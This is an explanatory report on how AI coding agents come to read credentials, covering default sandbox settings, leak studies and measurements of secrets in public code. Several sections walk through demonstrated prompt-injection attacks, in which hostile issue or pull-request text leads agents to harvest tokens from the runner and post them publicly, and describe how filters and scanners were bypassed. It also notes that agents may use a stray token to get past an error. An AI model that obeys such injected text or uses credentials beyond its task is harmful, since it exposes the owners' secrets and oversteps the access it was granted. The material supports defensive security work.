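# Scoping credentials for AI agents that can read their own execution environment

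## How an AI agent comes to hold credentials it can read

A credential is data that a service accepts as proof of authorization, such as a password, API key, access token or private key. A developer's laptop or a cloud server usually holds many credentials, because the programs running there use them to access code hosts, cloud providers and databases. Scoping a credential means limiting what its holder can do with it. System administrators have done this for decades, for both people and ordinary programs.

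An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it take actions. Many agents, especially those that write code, can run shell commands, the typed instructions a person uses to operate a computer from a terminal. Such an agent can usually read whatever the program that runs it can read, including credentials. It also chooses its next step partly based on text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, bug reports and other people's code.

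For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request (a proposal that a project's maintainers merge a change). The agent works on a rented cloud machine that holds a token for the company's code repositories, a cloud role that lets software on the machine use the company's storage, a key for publishing software packages, and an API key for the language model itself. The agent's commands don't need most of these credentials, but on a default setup they can read nearly all of them.

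### What a command inherits

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, defines agents as hybrids of conventional software and AI models, in which the model plans and the software's tools carry out the plan. A coding agent works roughly as follows. The developer starts a program such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex in a terminal. This program, the host process, sends the developer's request to a model, which normally runs on the provider's servers. The model returns text that names a command, such as one that runs the project's tests. The host process runs the command and sends its output back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

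The model acts on the machine only through commands, which the operating system handles like any others. On Linux and macOS, a new process normally runs under the same user account as the process that launched it. When it opens a file, the system compares that account with the file's owner and permissions, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the command. Marking a private key file "owner only" keeps out other accounts on the machine, as intended when many people shared one computer, but not the agent's command, which runs as the owner. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex "runs with the permissions of a real user by default". On a build server, the agent's commands run under a service account instead of a person's, and they can read whatever that account can read.

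File permissions could separate the agent from its user if the agent had its own account. OpenAI's engineers came close to this on Windows, though their aim was to cut off the agent's network access. The Windows firewall could not single out the agent's commands while they ran as the real user, so the engineers created two local accounts just for those commands. Simple file reads then began to fail because Windows accounts cannot, by default, read one another's profile directories. Wiesen explains that the team wanted the agent to read whatever the user can, so they added a setup step that grants the new accounts read access to the user's profile and the main program directories. The same setup stores the new accounts' passwords where those accounts cannot read them. The team could evidently withhold a particular secret, but withholding the user's files in general would have broken the product.

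### Where the credentials sit

The execution environment is everything the agent's commands can reach while they run: files, environment variables, information about other processes, local services and the network. Credentials turn up in all of these places, for sensible reasons that predate agents.

Environment variables are named text values that a process holds and, by default, copies to every process it launches. Developers put secrets there to keep them out of source code, and so that one program can run with a test key on one machine and a production key on another. Typical names are `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `NPM_TOKEN`, the latter for the JavaScript package registry. The copying makes these variables awkward for agents. In early 2025 Codex launched commands with its own environment. According to *feat*, the note Codex's developers attached to a code change that May, this made the API key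 Codex uses to reach OpenAI's models available to everything those commands ran.

Variables disappear when a session ends, so tools also keep credentials in configuration files at fixed locations. Amazon's cloud tools have a credentials file in the user's home directory, SSH (the standard protocol for logging in to remote machines) has a directory of private keys, and many projects have a `.env` file from which the program loads its settings at startup. An agent may have a legitimate reason to open `.env` and still read a credential it didn't need. Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents and so has a commercial interest in the problem, describes how this usually happens. Someone asks the agent to connect a program to an outside service, the agent opens `.env` to find out what the key is called, and the key's live value enters the model's context along with the name.

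Command-line tools also cache login credentials. When a person signs in to GitHub from the terminal through a browser, the tool saves the resulting token so that later commands need no login. Coding agents do the same with their own accounts. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex can store its credentials in either a file named `auth.json` or the operating system's keychain, a protected store for secrets.

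Software on a cloud machine can also get credentials without reading a file, by requesting them from a metadata service. This service is a network address, reachable only from the machine itself, that provides facts about the machine and temporary credentials for whatever role the owner has attached to it. Cloud providers built it so that nobody would have to copy a long-lived key onto each server. Any process that can reach the address can normally request the credentials. Sharma and Sedai (2026) note in *Breached in 86 seconds*, a Microsoft security blog post, that legitimate software and an attacker's software call the same endpoint with the same headers, so traffic alone is not enough to tell them apart.

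Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines, can mount a service account token as a file in a container so that the software there can call the cluster's internal services. According to Sharma and Sedai, a single container serving an AI model can yield these in-cluster tokens, credentials for the build pipeline, and access to the customer's Azure account through the metadata service. They call this "credential density". They also report that 51% of the workload identities they observed in production, which belong to running software rather than to people, were completely inactive.

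A signing socket lets an AI agent use a private key that it cannot copy. The program `ssh-agent`, which has nothing to do with AI, holds an unlocked key in memory and signs login challenges for any program that connects to its socket, a local communication channel. The user types the passphrase only once. A coding agent with access to the socket can then log in wherever the key works for as long as the socket is open. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a design for keeping secrets away from agents, rejects plain socket forwarding for this reason, calling it "a powerful ambient channel whose misuse is hard to bound". Other local sockets can give an agent even more access. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code that access to the socket of Docker, the container software, effectively gives access to the whole host machine.

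### Why reading is enough

Most of these stores hold bearer tokens or credentials that behave like them. A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, with no further proof. Jin and colleagues cite the warning about this in RFC 6750, the internet standard for such tokens. An agent holding a bearer token can both use it and reveal it, and nothing in the token distinguishes the two. An agent can also reveal a token in more ways than ordinary software can, since a model can repeat it in a log message, a tool call or a summary.

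A token that was in one file before a task may be in several places afterward, even without an attack. When a command prints a file that contains a token, the host process sends that output to the model, usually over the network to the provider's servers. Codex also saves session transcripts on disk by default.

### What coding agents can read by default

The documentation of the two leading coding agents in 2026 shows tighter defaults for writing than for reading.

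Claude Code has a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around shell commands, but it is off by default. Without it, commands have the user's full access, and the remaining safeguard is the permission rules and prompts that determine whether a command runs. Commands that only read can run without a prompt. With the sandbox on, commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any others the user adds, and they need approval to connect to a new network domain. They can still read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, this includes credential files, and "there is no built-in credential deny list". Users have to name each file and variable they want to protect.

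The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while Claude's built-in tool for reading files follows separate permission rules. According to a University of Vermont guide, a sandbox rule that blocks a path for shell commands does not stop the built-in tool from opening it. A permission rule that denies reads of the file is the better choice because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code merges the paths in such rules into the sandbox's configuration, so one rule covers both routes when the sandbox is on. The sandbox does not run on native Windows, and on other systems, if a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has set it to stop instead.

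Codex starts from a stricter position. It runs every command and its child processes in a sandbox, where by default they have no network access and can write only within the workspace. Reading is again less restricted, and Wiesen describes the default as permission to read files "almost anywhere". The September 2026 edition of OpenAI's sample configuration, titled *示例配置* on the Chinese-language site, lists passing all environment variables to commands as the default. It also lists the filter that removes variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names as skipped by default, although the sample file itself turns the filter on. The May edition, *Sample Configuration*, listed the filter as active by default, so a cautious administrator would set the value explicitly.

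Users can narrow this access. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which covers a beta feature, includes a ready-made profile that denies reads across the disk except in the workspace and a minimal set of directories that common tools need. The hosted version of Codex goes further by default. It runs in a container that OpenAI manages, and according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the secrets a customer configures are available only while a setup phase installs dependencies, and the system removes them before the agent begins work. This is the clearest case among current defaults of a task using a secret that the agent never sees.

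NCC Group, a security consultancy that examined Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, notes that some coding agents leave sandboxing off by default and that implementations differ between operating systems.

Vendors leave reads open because building and testing software draws on compilers, libraries, caches and settings scattered over the disk, and an agent that cannot read them fails at ordinary work. Wiesen's team considered AppContainer, a sandbox built into Windows, but rejected it because it suits applications whose needs are known in advance, whereas a coding agent may call on almost any tool. Blocking commands from the network reduces the harm that open reads can do, but only while the network stays closed, and the model still receives the text. Anthropic advises that effective sandboxing needs both filesystem and network isolation, because without limits on the network a compromised agent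 could send out SSH keys.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has authority from one party and is tricked by another into using it on the second party's behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy used the term in 1988 to describe an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write debugging output to any file they named. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company's billing records happened to be stored. A customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler did.

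According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler could not specify which of its permissions to use for which file. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning power a program has merely because of where it runs, without presenting a permission chosen for the particular action. A shell command uses ambient authority when it opens a key file because it runs as the developer, or when it requests cloud credentials from the metadata service. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable permission that also identifies the thing it applies to. If customers had been required to provide a capability for the output file instead of its name, this customer would not have had one to provide.

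An agent fits the description closely. It acts with the developer's authority, but it can take instructions from someone else through prompt injection, in which the agent follows text placed in material it reads as an instruction. Kim and colleagues distinguish direct injection, in which the attacker controls part of the user's input, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in a web page or document that the agent retrieves. In the example of the failing test, a comment in the test file or a reply in the bug report could carry an indirect injection.

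But an AI agent differs from Hardy's compiler in ways that matter for the remedies. The compiler could only do what its code provided for, so the customer's trick was limited to supplying a bad file name. An agent decides what to do as it goes, so injected text can introduce steps that no designer anticipated. Hardy's customer also never acquired the compiler's permission, whereas an agent can print a bearer token, which an attacker can then use from anywhere without the agent. An agent can also overstep without being deceived, for instance by using a stray token to get past an error.

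Capabilities therefore help less than they did with the compiler. Even if the agent's only permission were to push changes to one repository, injected text could still induce it to push a harmful change there. In Hardy's case, the customer would have had to supply a capability they lacked, whereas the agent already has the capability and decides where to apply it based on text from several authors. Removing ambient authority is still very valuable because it keeps the agent from using the cloud role and the publishing key, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the access the task needs.

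The broader principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. It concerns how much authority a program has, while ambient authority concerns how the program exercises it. A metadata service that provides a role with access to a single storage folder may satisfy least privilege, yet every process on the machine can still use that role without requesting permission. Least privilege is awkward to apply to an agent because the user often does not know at the start which files and services the task will involve.

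### What the task needs and what the agent can read

The scope of any credential depends on what it permits (its permission scope), which services accept it (its audience), how long it works (its lifetime) and who can present it. Anyone who holds a bearer token can present it, while a proof-of-possession credential also requires the presenter to show control of a private key.

The table shows the answers to the first three questions for the example machine, using invented but ordinary details. The answer to the fourth is "anyone with a copy" in every row.

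| Credential and location | What the agent's commands need from it | What it permits | Who accepts it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token, in the GitHub login file | Push one branch and open one pull request in one repository | Reading and changing every repository the developer can reach | The code host | Until someone revokes it |
| Cloud role, through the metadata service | Nothing | Reading and changing the company's stored data | The cloud provider's services | A few hours, but the machine can request a fresh copy |
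| Publishing key, in an environment variable | Nothing | Releasing new versions of the company's packages | The package registry | Until someone revokes it |
| Model API key, in the host process's environment | Nothing | Using the model at the company's expense | The model provider | Until someone revokes it |

The agent cannot run without the model API key, but only the host process has to present it, and the commands do not need it. The repository token is harder to withhold, because a command has to push the branch, and the token in the file permits far more than that. The company can either issue a narrower token or use a credential broker, a separate trusted program that holds the secret and completes the request on the agent's behalf.

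With Claude Code's sandbox off, a command on this machine can reach all four. Turning the sandbox on puts the metadata service behind the network controls but leaves the login file and the variables readable. Codex's defaults block all network access, including to the metadata service, but leave the file and, according to the September configuration, the variables readable. However, the developer asked for a pull request, which a command cannot open without the network. Somebody therefore has to let the agent connect to the code host during the task, and by then the agent may already have read the other credentials.

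## What counts as a credential leak, and how often leaks are found

The word "leak" covers at least four different events. A credential is exposed if the agent could read it, and read if a command or tool the agent ran obtained its value. It is disclosed once it reaches someone not entitled to it, and misused once anyone, including the agent, uses it beyond its purpose. If the agent on the example machine opens the GitHub login file, sees the token and does nothing with it, some security reports would count that as a leak and others would not.

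These events often happen in that order, but they don't have to. An agent can misuse a private key through a signing socket without ever reading it. It can read a cloud credential and use it to get past an error without disclosing it. A key can also sit in a public repository for years without anybody misusing it. Each event calls for a different response. An owner can restrict access to an exposed key but has to revoke a disclosed one.

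Published definitions set different boundaries. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe a five-step chain: a secret enters a prompt or file, the system copies it, something triggers a request for it, the agent acts with it, and someone replays it elsewhere. They sell a vault that keeps keys away from agents. Their chain follows the key's path and treats copying into logs and memory as a single step, regardless of who can read the copies. They are careful about evidence, though. They note that when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and apps, reported unauthorized access to its customers' stored secrets in June 2024, this did not establish that the intruder took or used every one of them.

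### Hard cases

An agent that prints a `.env` file to find the name of a setting has read every key in it, and the model provider normally receives the keys too. Strictly, sending the provider a database password is a disclosure, because the customer agreed to share its code but gave the provider no right to the password. Nothing new is disclosed if the key is the model API key, which the provider issued, or if the model runs on the customer's own hardware. The provider is a far less worrying recipient than a stranger, but it may store what it receives. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company normally keeps business customers' Claude Code data for 30 days, and keeps consumers' data for five years if they allow its use for improving models. Enterprise customers can arrange for it to keep none.

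Claude Code also copies the output into a transcript on the developer's disk. Anthropic says that these transcripts are unencrypted, that file permissions are their only protection, and that Claude Code normally deletes them after 30 days. The transcript is a second exposed copy of the key, in a place where few people would look for it. This is not a disclosure, because no new person has the key at this point. However, a later agent session on an unrelated project may be able to read the transcript, even if the developer has since blocked access to the original `.env` file.

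A local copy can become public without any further action by the agent. When a user tells Claude Code to always allow a certain command, the program saves the exact text of the command, including any key typed into it, in a settings file inside the project. If the project is a JavaScript package, the standard publishing tool may include that file in the release. *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, by the security company Lakera, covers about 46,500 new or updated packages. Lakera found the settings file in 428 of them and credentials in 33 of those files, spread over 30 packages. Credentials therefore appeared in one in 13 of the settings files but in fewer than one in a thousand packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes these credentials as "live", but Lakera doesn't report testing whether they worked, and its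 list includes passwords for local test accounts.

### Credential leaks in agent skills

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the tools that agents run handle credentials. A skill is an add-on that combines plain-language instructions with scripts. The agent software places the instructions in the model's context, and the model runs the scripts, which inherit the host process's access. The paper defines a leak as the exposure of a credential to any recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs, so its count includes keys that only the model has seen.

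The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a February 12, 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a large marketplace for skills. They searched the instructions and source code for signs of credentials, such as typical key prefixes and variable names, and found at least one match in 8,679 skills. They kept matches in the instructions only if they were near a verb such as "send" or "store", or near wording typical of prompt injection or social engineering. They kept matches in the code only if they flowed into a function that sends data over the network, writes to a log or handles files. This left 3,156 skills.

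Each of these skills ran in its own container, under Claude Code with default settings. Fake keys were planted in environment variables, configuration files and the skill's documented parameters. Each key carried a marker unique to the skill, which made it recognizable in network traffic, unexpected files or the program's output. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary request and three times with hostile text in the material it processed, such as a web page containing an instruction for the agent to output the API key. The 1,427 skills that showed signs of leakage in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run stayed in the study.

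Many skills have to send a key somewhere to work. Three of the authors therefore checked the behavior of each of the 1,427 skills against its documentation, and cleared 907 of them. The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 issues. The reviewers attributed 437 of these skills to careless development and 83 to malice.

The true rate could be higher than 3.1%, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and lost track of a key when a program copied it to another variable before sending it. On the other hand, the study kept any skill that leaked even once under hostile text. The 3.1% is a share of the skills offered in one marketplace, so estimating how often users run a leaky skill would require installation data.

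### Why debug output dominates

The careless skills account for 1,371 of the 1,708 issues. Of those 1,371, 1,007 (73.5%, or 59% of all issues) fall into the paper's "information exposure" category, mostly leftover debugging statements that print a credential.

Programmers often print values to check their work. Printing a key on a developer's own terminal does little harm, because the person reading the output already has the key. When an agent runs the script, the printed key enters the model's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed its access token along with the refresh token that can obtain new ones. An attacker who could get text in front of the agent could then ask it for the tokens. Without the debugging line, the script would have used the tokens without exposing them to the model.

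Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove recognizable credentials from command output before the model receives it. This filter would catch keys with a standard format, such as OpenAI's or Amazon's, but would miss many ordinary passwords because they have no such format.

Program output also ends up in logs that other people can read. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of AI apps on public hosting sites, examined 1,807 public Hugging Face apps with developer mode switched on and found that 15 leaked access tokens in their logs. Another 138 apps logged sensitive credentials that users had entered, such as OpenAI keys. Most of these apps are probably not agents with a shell, but they show how printing a key can disclose it to outsiders as well as to the model.

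The other careless patterns are less common. Chen and colleagues found keys written into the source or documentation of 107 skills. Another 77 passed credentials in ways such as command-line arguments, which other processes on the machine can see. Five left them in places such as shell history and temporary files, and one of these wrote a private signing key to a folder that every account on the machine can usually read. By contrast, 68 skills sent credentials to an attacker's server, which is disclosure under any definition.

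### What "89.6% exploitable" means

Of the 520 skills, 466 (89.6%) leaked a credential through at least one channel while running. The other 54 had keys in their source code but leaked nothing at runtime. The paper's abstract states that 89.6% of leaked credentials are "immediately exploitable", but the figure is a share of skills. It also doesn't measure how many real keys worked, because the keys in the sandbox were fake.

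The paper also says that these leaks happened during normal execution, which fits poorly with its results. Of the 520 skills, 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and qualified because of the runs with hostile text. The other 283, or 1.7% of the sample, leaked repeatedly with no attack. That 1.7% better estimates how often skills leak in everyday use, while the 3.1% is better for judging how many could leak if someone tried to make them.

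Keys in source code are a separate problem because anyone can download them. Developers fixed 91.6% of these cases after researchers reported them, but the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. Revoking a key makes every copy of it useless, including those that remain after it is deleted from the original repository.

### Secrets in public code

Companies that sell security products run the largest scans of public code. GitGuardian, which sells tools that detect secrets, publishes its annual count in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). *The New .env* examines the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, and comes from Radware, which sells a product that monitors agents for sensitive information. Both companies describe their methods in some detail, including how much they scanned, which matters as much as how many leaks they found.

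| Scan | What it covered | What it found | Share confirmed as working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian, all public GitHub commits in 2025 | 1.94 billion commits | 28.65 million new secrets | Not given for the total |
| GitGuardian, agent tool configuration files in 2025 | Number of files not given | 24,008 unique secrets | 8.8% (2,117) |
| Radware, agent instruction files | About 100,000 files in 45,000 repositories | About 100 valuable credentials and 300 weak ones | 60% of those it could test |
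| Lakera, Claude Code settings files | 428 files in about 46,500 packages | 33 files with credentials | Not given |

GitGuardian reports that new secrets rose by 34% in 2025, the largest jump it has recorded. But public commits (saved sets of changes to a project) rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. The company attributes the growth mainly to the volume of new code. The totals also depend on the detector. The previous edition of the report counted 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but a 34% rise to 28.65 million in 2025 implies about 21.4 million for 2024. GitGuardian says it reprocessed the earlier years with a better filter for false positives. Kenney and colleagues call the earlier count a vendor's measurement, not a census, and that applies to the new count too.

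GitGuardian's best-known finding about agents is that commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate, 3.2% against 1.5%. One problem with this comparison is that GitGuardian describes the 1.5% as the share of commits that contain a credential, but it equals the number of secrets divided by the number of commits. One commit can contain dozens of secrets, so the share of commits with any secret is probably lower.

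The annual figure of 3.2% for Claude Code commits is also higher than any of GitGuardian's monthly figures, and GitGuardian does not explain the difference. The monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%) and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human-only commits. Claude Code commits were also about twice as long as other commits from April, though that gap had closed by the end of the year. When commits are twice as long, twice as many secrets per commit is roughly the ordinary rate per line.

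There is reasonably good evidence that Claude Code commits leaked credentials more often in mid-2025, but only weak evidence that they still did at the end of the year. GitGuardian suggests that better models helped reduce leaks, pointing to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in late September. The mix of users may also have changed, since Claude Code commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

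The configuration files in the table belong to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. GitGuardian blames many of these leaks on setup guides for popular tools, which show users how to put an API key directly in the configuration file. Users then commit the file with the rest of the project. Calculating a leak rate from the 24,008 secrets would require knowing how many of these files GitGuardian examined.

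Radware searched files such as `GEMINI.md`, in which developers describe a project's rules to an agent, for credentials. An agent typically reads this file at the start of every session, so a key in it goes to the model each time. A broad pattern search flagged 24,441 files. A Claude model then sorted the matches into valuable credentials, weak ones and false alarms, and Radware's researchers manually reviewed everything it had marked as valuable or weak.

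According to Radware's summary, about 0.7% of files of one common type, `AGENT.md`, contained a real credential. That figure, 99 of 14,289 files, includes files with only weak credentials, such as passwords for test databases. Only 24 of the 14,289, or 0.17%, held a valuable credential. Across all the files scanned, the rate for valuable credentials was about 0.1%. The scan left out `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, the files that Claude Code and Codex normally read, so it provides no direct estimate for the two leading coding agents.

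### Whether a key was live

A string that looks like a key may be a working key, an expired one or an example. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of the agents' social network Moltbook, counted 572 strings that matched API key patterns in public posts and comments by 101 agents. If the keys were real, the agents themselves disclosed them, but a pattern match can't show whether a key is real.

The only way to find out whether a leaked key works is to try it, and companies do this differently. GitGuardian's 8.8% is a share of all the secrets it detected in MCP files. Radware's 60% is a share of the keys that had passed a manual review and whose provider offered a free, harmless way to test them. Radware does not report how many there were. The two percentages therefore don't conflict, and neither applies to leaked keys in general. An academic study, *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and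 colleagues, 2026), scanned websites and identified 1,748 valid keys for 14 services.

A key can be unsafe even if a test of it failed or was never run. Many credentials open internal systems that an outsider cannot reach to test, and GitGuardian has 1.3 million secrets that it cannot check. Of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked when it retested them in January 2026. A working key may never have been misused, and only the records of the service that accepts it could show whether it was.

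### Whether an agent or a person put it there

Researchers usually look for AI involvement in the commit that introduced a key. GitGuardian counts a commit as AI-assisted if a known AI account made it or its message names an AI tool as a co-author. Radware searched for similar signs in the commits that added keys to instruction files, found them in only 10% to 16%, and concluded that people had typed in most of the keys themselves. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI-assisted development in 72% of the skills with keys in their source code.

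The two groups studied different material, and skills are more likely to be machine-written than a developer's notes to an agent. The method can also misattribute leaks in both directions. A person can commit an agent's work without any label, so an unlabeled commit is weak evidence that no agent was involved. A label shows only that an AI tool helped, and the developer may have pasted the key into the prompt. Radware's conclusion is still plausible, since a developer who wants an agent to run something has an obvious reason to give it a working key.

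### What happens in private

Public scans find only published secrets, and most of what an agent can read is never published. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored in 2025 and in 32.2% of internal ones. It also analyzed secrets that attackers had collected by spreading malware through JavaScript packages. On 6,943 compromised machines, it counted 33,185 unique secrets, and at least 3,760 of them still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. An agent on one of those machines could have found the same key in a settings file, a build output or a tool's cache, so blocking one path would often not have been enough to protect the key. Most of the machines were build servers, and all had installed an infected package, so they are not a random sample of developers' laptops.

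Records of exchanges between users and agents are even rarer. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) analyzes 230,935 session logs from an agent framework for security testing. In 1,059 of them (0.46%), the user had pasted at least one credential into the prompt, often by copying in the contents of a `.env` file. The company behind the framework offers the data to customers, and the paper argues that security teams should run their own private models. Security testers are an unusual group, and some of the tokens came from web traffic they had captured. The count also excludes keys that the agent's commands printed, which are the main problem in the study of skills.

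Nobody has a good estimate of how often agents read credentials they don't need. Operating systems don't normally log every file a process opens, although an administrator can turn on such logging, as Chen and colleagues did in their containers. A company could also search its agents' transcripts for known keys before the transcripts are deleted. That would find keys that reached the model, but it would miss a script that opened a key file, sent the contents elsewhere and printed only that it had finished.

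## Leaks caused by hostile text or hostile code

Careless developers caused most of the leaks described so far. An outsider can also cause one deliberately by getting text or code into the agent's execution environment. Hostile text works through prompt injection, so it succeeds only if the model follows it. Hostile code runs with the same access as the agent's commands, and it can read a key file even if the model never sees the code.

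### Why build systems put secrets near strangers' text

The best-documented cases of hostile text come from automated build systems. A GitHub project can define workflows, which are lists of steps that run on a temporary machine called a runner. Events in the repository trigger them, such as a pull request, a comment or a new issue (a bug report or request). Projects used workflows to test and release software long before they had agents. Releasing a package requires a publishing key, deploying a service requires a cloud credential, and reporting a test result requires a token for the repository. Public projects invite anyone to contribute, so strangers can trigger workflows in the same system that holds the project's secrets.

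GitHub limits this danger for code by withholding a project's secrets, by default, when a pull request comes from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository). Some maintainers choose a trigger that provides the secrets anyway, for example so that the workflow can label outsiders' pull requests. Issues and comments contain no code for the runner to test, so GitHub runs the project's own workflow on them with the secrets available. That was fairly safe as long as the workflow treated the text as data, although a badly written script could still run part of it as a command. If the workflow passes the text to a language model, the model may treat any of it as an instruction.

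An agent also needs its own secret, the model API key. A project that wants an agent to answer strangers' issues normally has to put that key in a run that strangers can start. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on these workflows, reports that the agent also gets a repository token, a shell on the runner and the ability to post public comments. The study uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that reviews contributions ordinarily has all three, since it holds credentials, reads what strangers write and replies in public. A pull request can also include a configuration file that the agent loads as higher-priority context.

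### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack on three vendors' agents, which he had developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He called it "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that attackers usually use to direct malware, though this attack needs no such server. An outsider writes instructions on GitHub, and the workflow passes them to the agent. The agent runs commands that collect credentials from the runner's processes, then publishes the results on GitHub, where the outsider can read them.

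The table draws on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and on Guan's own account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). All three attacks were demonstrations.

| Agent | Where the hostile text was | Credentials obtained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key and repository token | Blocked one command, expanded the documentation, paid $100 |
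| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title and comments of an issue | Gemini API key | Added protective wording to the model's standing instructions, paid $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden part of an issue | Two GitHub tokens, a Copilot token and a one-time job code | Called it a known limitation, said it was exploring restrictions, paid $500 |

Outsiders could attack some of the three agents more easily than others. Anthropic's tool reviews pull requests, and by default GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that outsiders submit from forks. The attack works if the project has overridden that default or if the attacker can already create branches in the repository. Google's agent responds to issues, which that default does not cover. GitHub's agent starts work only when a maintainer assigns it an issue, but GitHub's web page did not display the hostile part of the issue, so the maintainer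 would have seen only a harmless request.

Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Its software had inserted the title directly into the prompt, placed no limit on the tools Claude could use, and let Claude's process inherit every environment variable. The company told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and blocked the command he had used to list processes. Guan objects that other commands can obtain the same information, and that a reviewing agent should have only the tools on a short approved list. He told SecurityWeek that he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix, but his criticism of the design is strong because a shell offers many ways to read the same data.

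The attack on Copilot is the most informative because GitHub had built three defenses outside the model. A filter removed sensitive variables from the environment of the agent's shell commands, but the commands could read those variables from other processes on the runner. A scanner checked the agent's changes for secrets before publication, but it recognized keys by their usual format and missed them in an altered one. A firewall restricted where the runner could connect, but it had to allow GitHub because the agent pushes its changes there. The output filter that Chen and colleagues proposed for skills has the same weakness as the scanner, since an attacker can alter a key's format to get past it.

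GitHub first closed the report as a known issue without significant risk, but reopened it after Guan showed from the agent's code that the designers had meant to prevent this kind of leak. The filter would have worked if the secrets had been in a process that the agent's commands could not inspect.

### Later findings on Claude Code's workflow

A flaw in the check on who may start an agent can matter as much as a flaw in what the agent can read. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw in that check in Anthropic's general-purpose workflow for running Claude Code on GitHub. According to The Hacker News (2026), the workflow accepted any account whose name marked it as a bot, on the assumption that administrators install bots deliberately. However, anyone can register a bot on GitHub and use it to open an issue in any public repository. Only one of the workflow's two modes also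 checked that a human was behind the account.

RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, then wrote an issue that looked like an error message and refined the wording until Claude ran the commands in it as a way to recover. The commands read the process's environment variables, which included what a program needs to request a signed statement identifying the running workflow. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, anyone with that statement could exchange it for a token with full write access to the repository's code, issues and workflows. Removing stored repository tokens from the runner would therefore not have prevented the attack, because the agent could still read what it needed to get a new one.

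Anthropic's own repository for the workflow ran the vulnerable version, so an attacker could have changed code that thousands of other projects download. RyotaK reported the flaw in January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it within four days. The attack on Anthropic's workflow was a demonstration, but RyotaK notes that attackers had exploited variants of the misconfigurations the article describes before it came out in June.

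Microsoft's threat researchers found another way to get secrets from the same workflow. *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (AI Red Team, 2026), a summary of their June post, describes a prompt injection that worked "under specific conditions". Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) says that hostile content in an issue or pull request directs the agent to send out secrets such as API keys, and that Anthropic patched the flaw on May 5. In August, the security company Novee presented more critical flaws at the Black Hat conference, in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single untrusted issue could again be enough to compromise an automated workflow.

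These findings all concern particular products. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how projects use such products. The researchers studied 1,033 reusable workflow components that call AI models to learn where outside text enters a prompt and where the model's output goes next. They then built a tool that traces this flow and ran it on 13,392 agent workflows from 10,792 repositories. The tool flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker. Since one workflow can have several vulnerabilities, at most 3.7% of the workflows had a confirmed one. The tool may have missed others, and some of the confirmed flaws may not expose a credential, because the count covers injection in general.

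Wang and colleagues also distinguish text that reaches the agent's prompt from text that passes through the agent into a later script. The second kind can be dangerous even when a project sensibly gives its agent no secrets. Suppose the agent's only task is to suggest a title for each new issue. If the next step of the workflow has the repository token and inserts that title into a shell command, a stranger who can influence the title may be able to run commands with the token.

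### The Nx compromise

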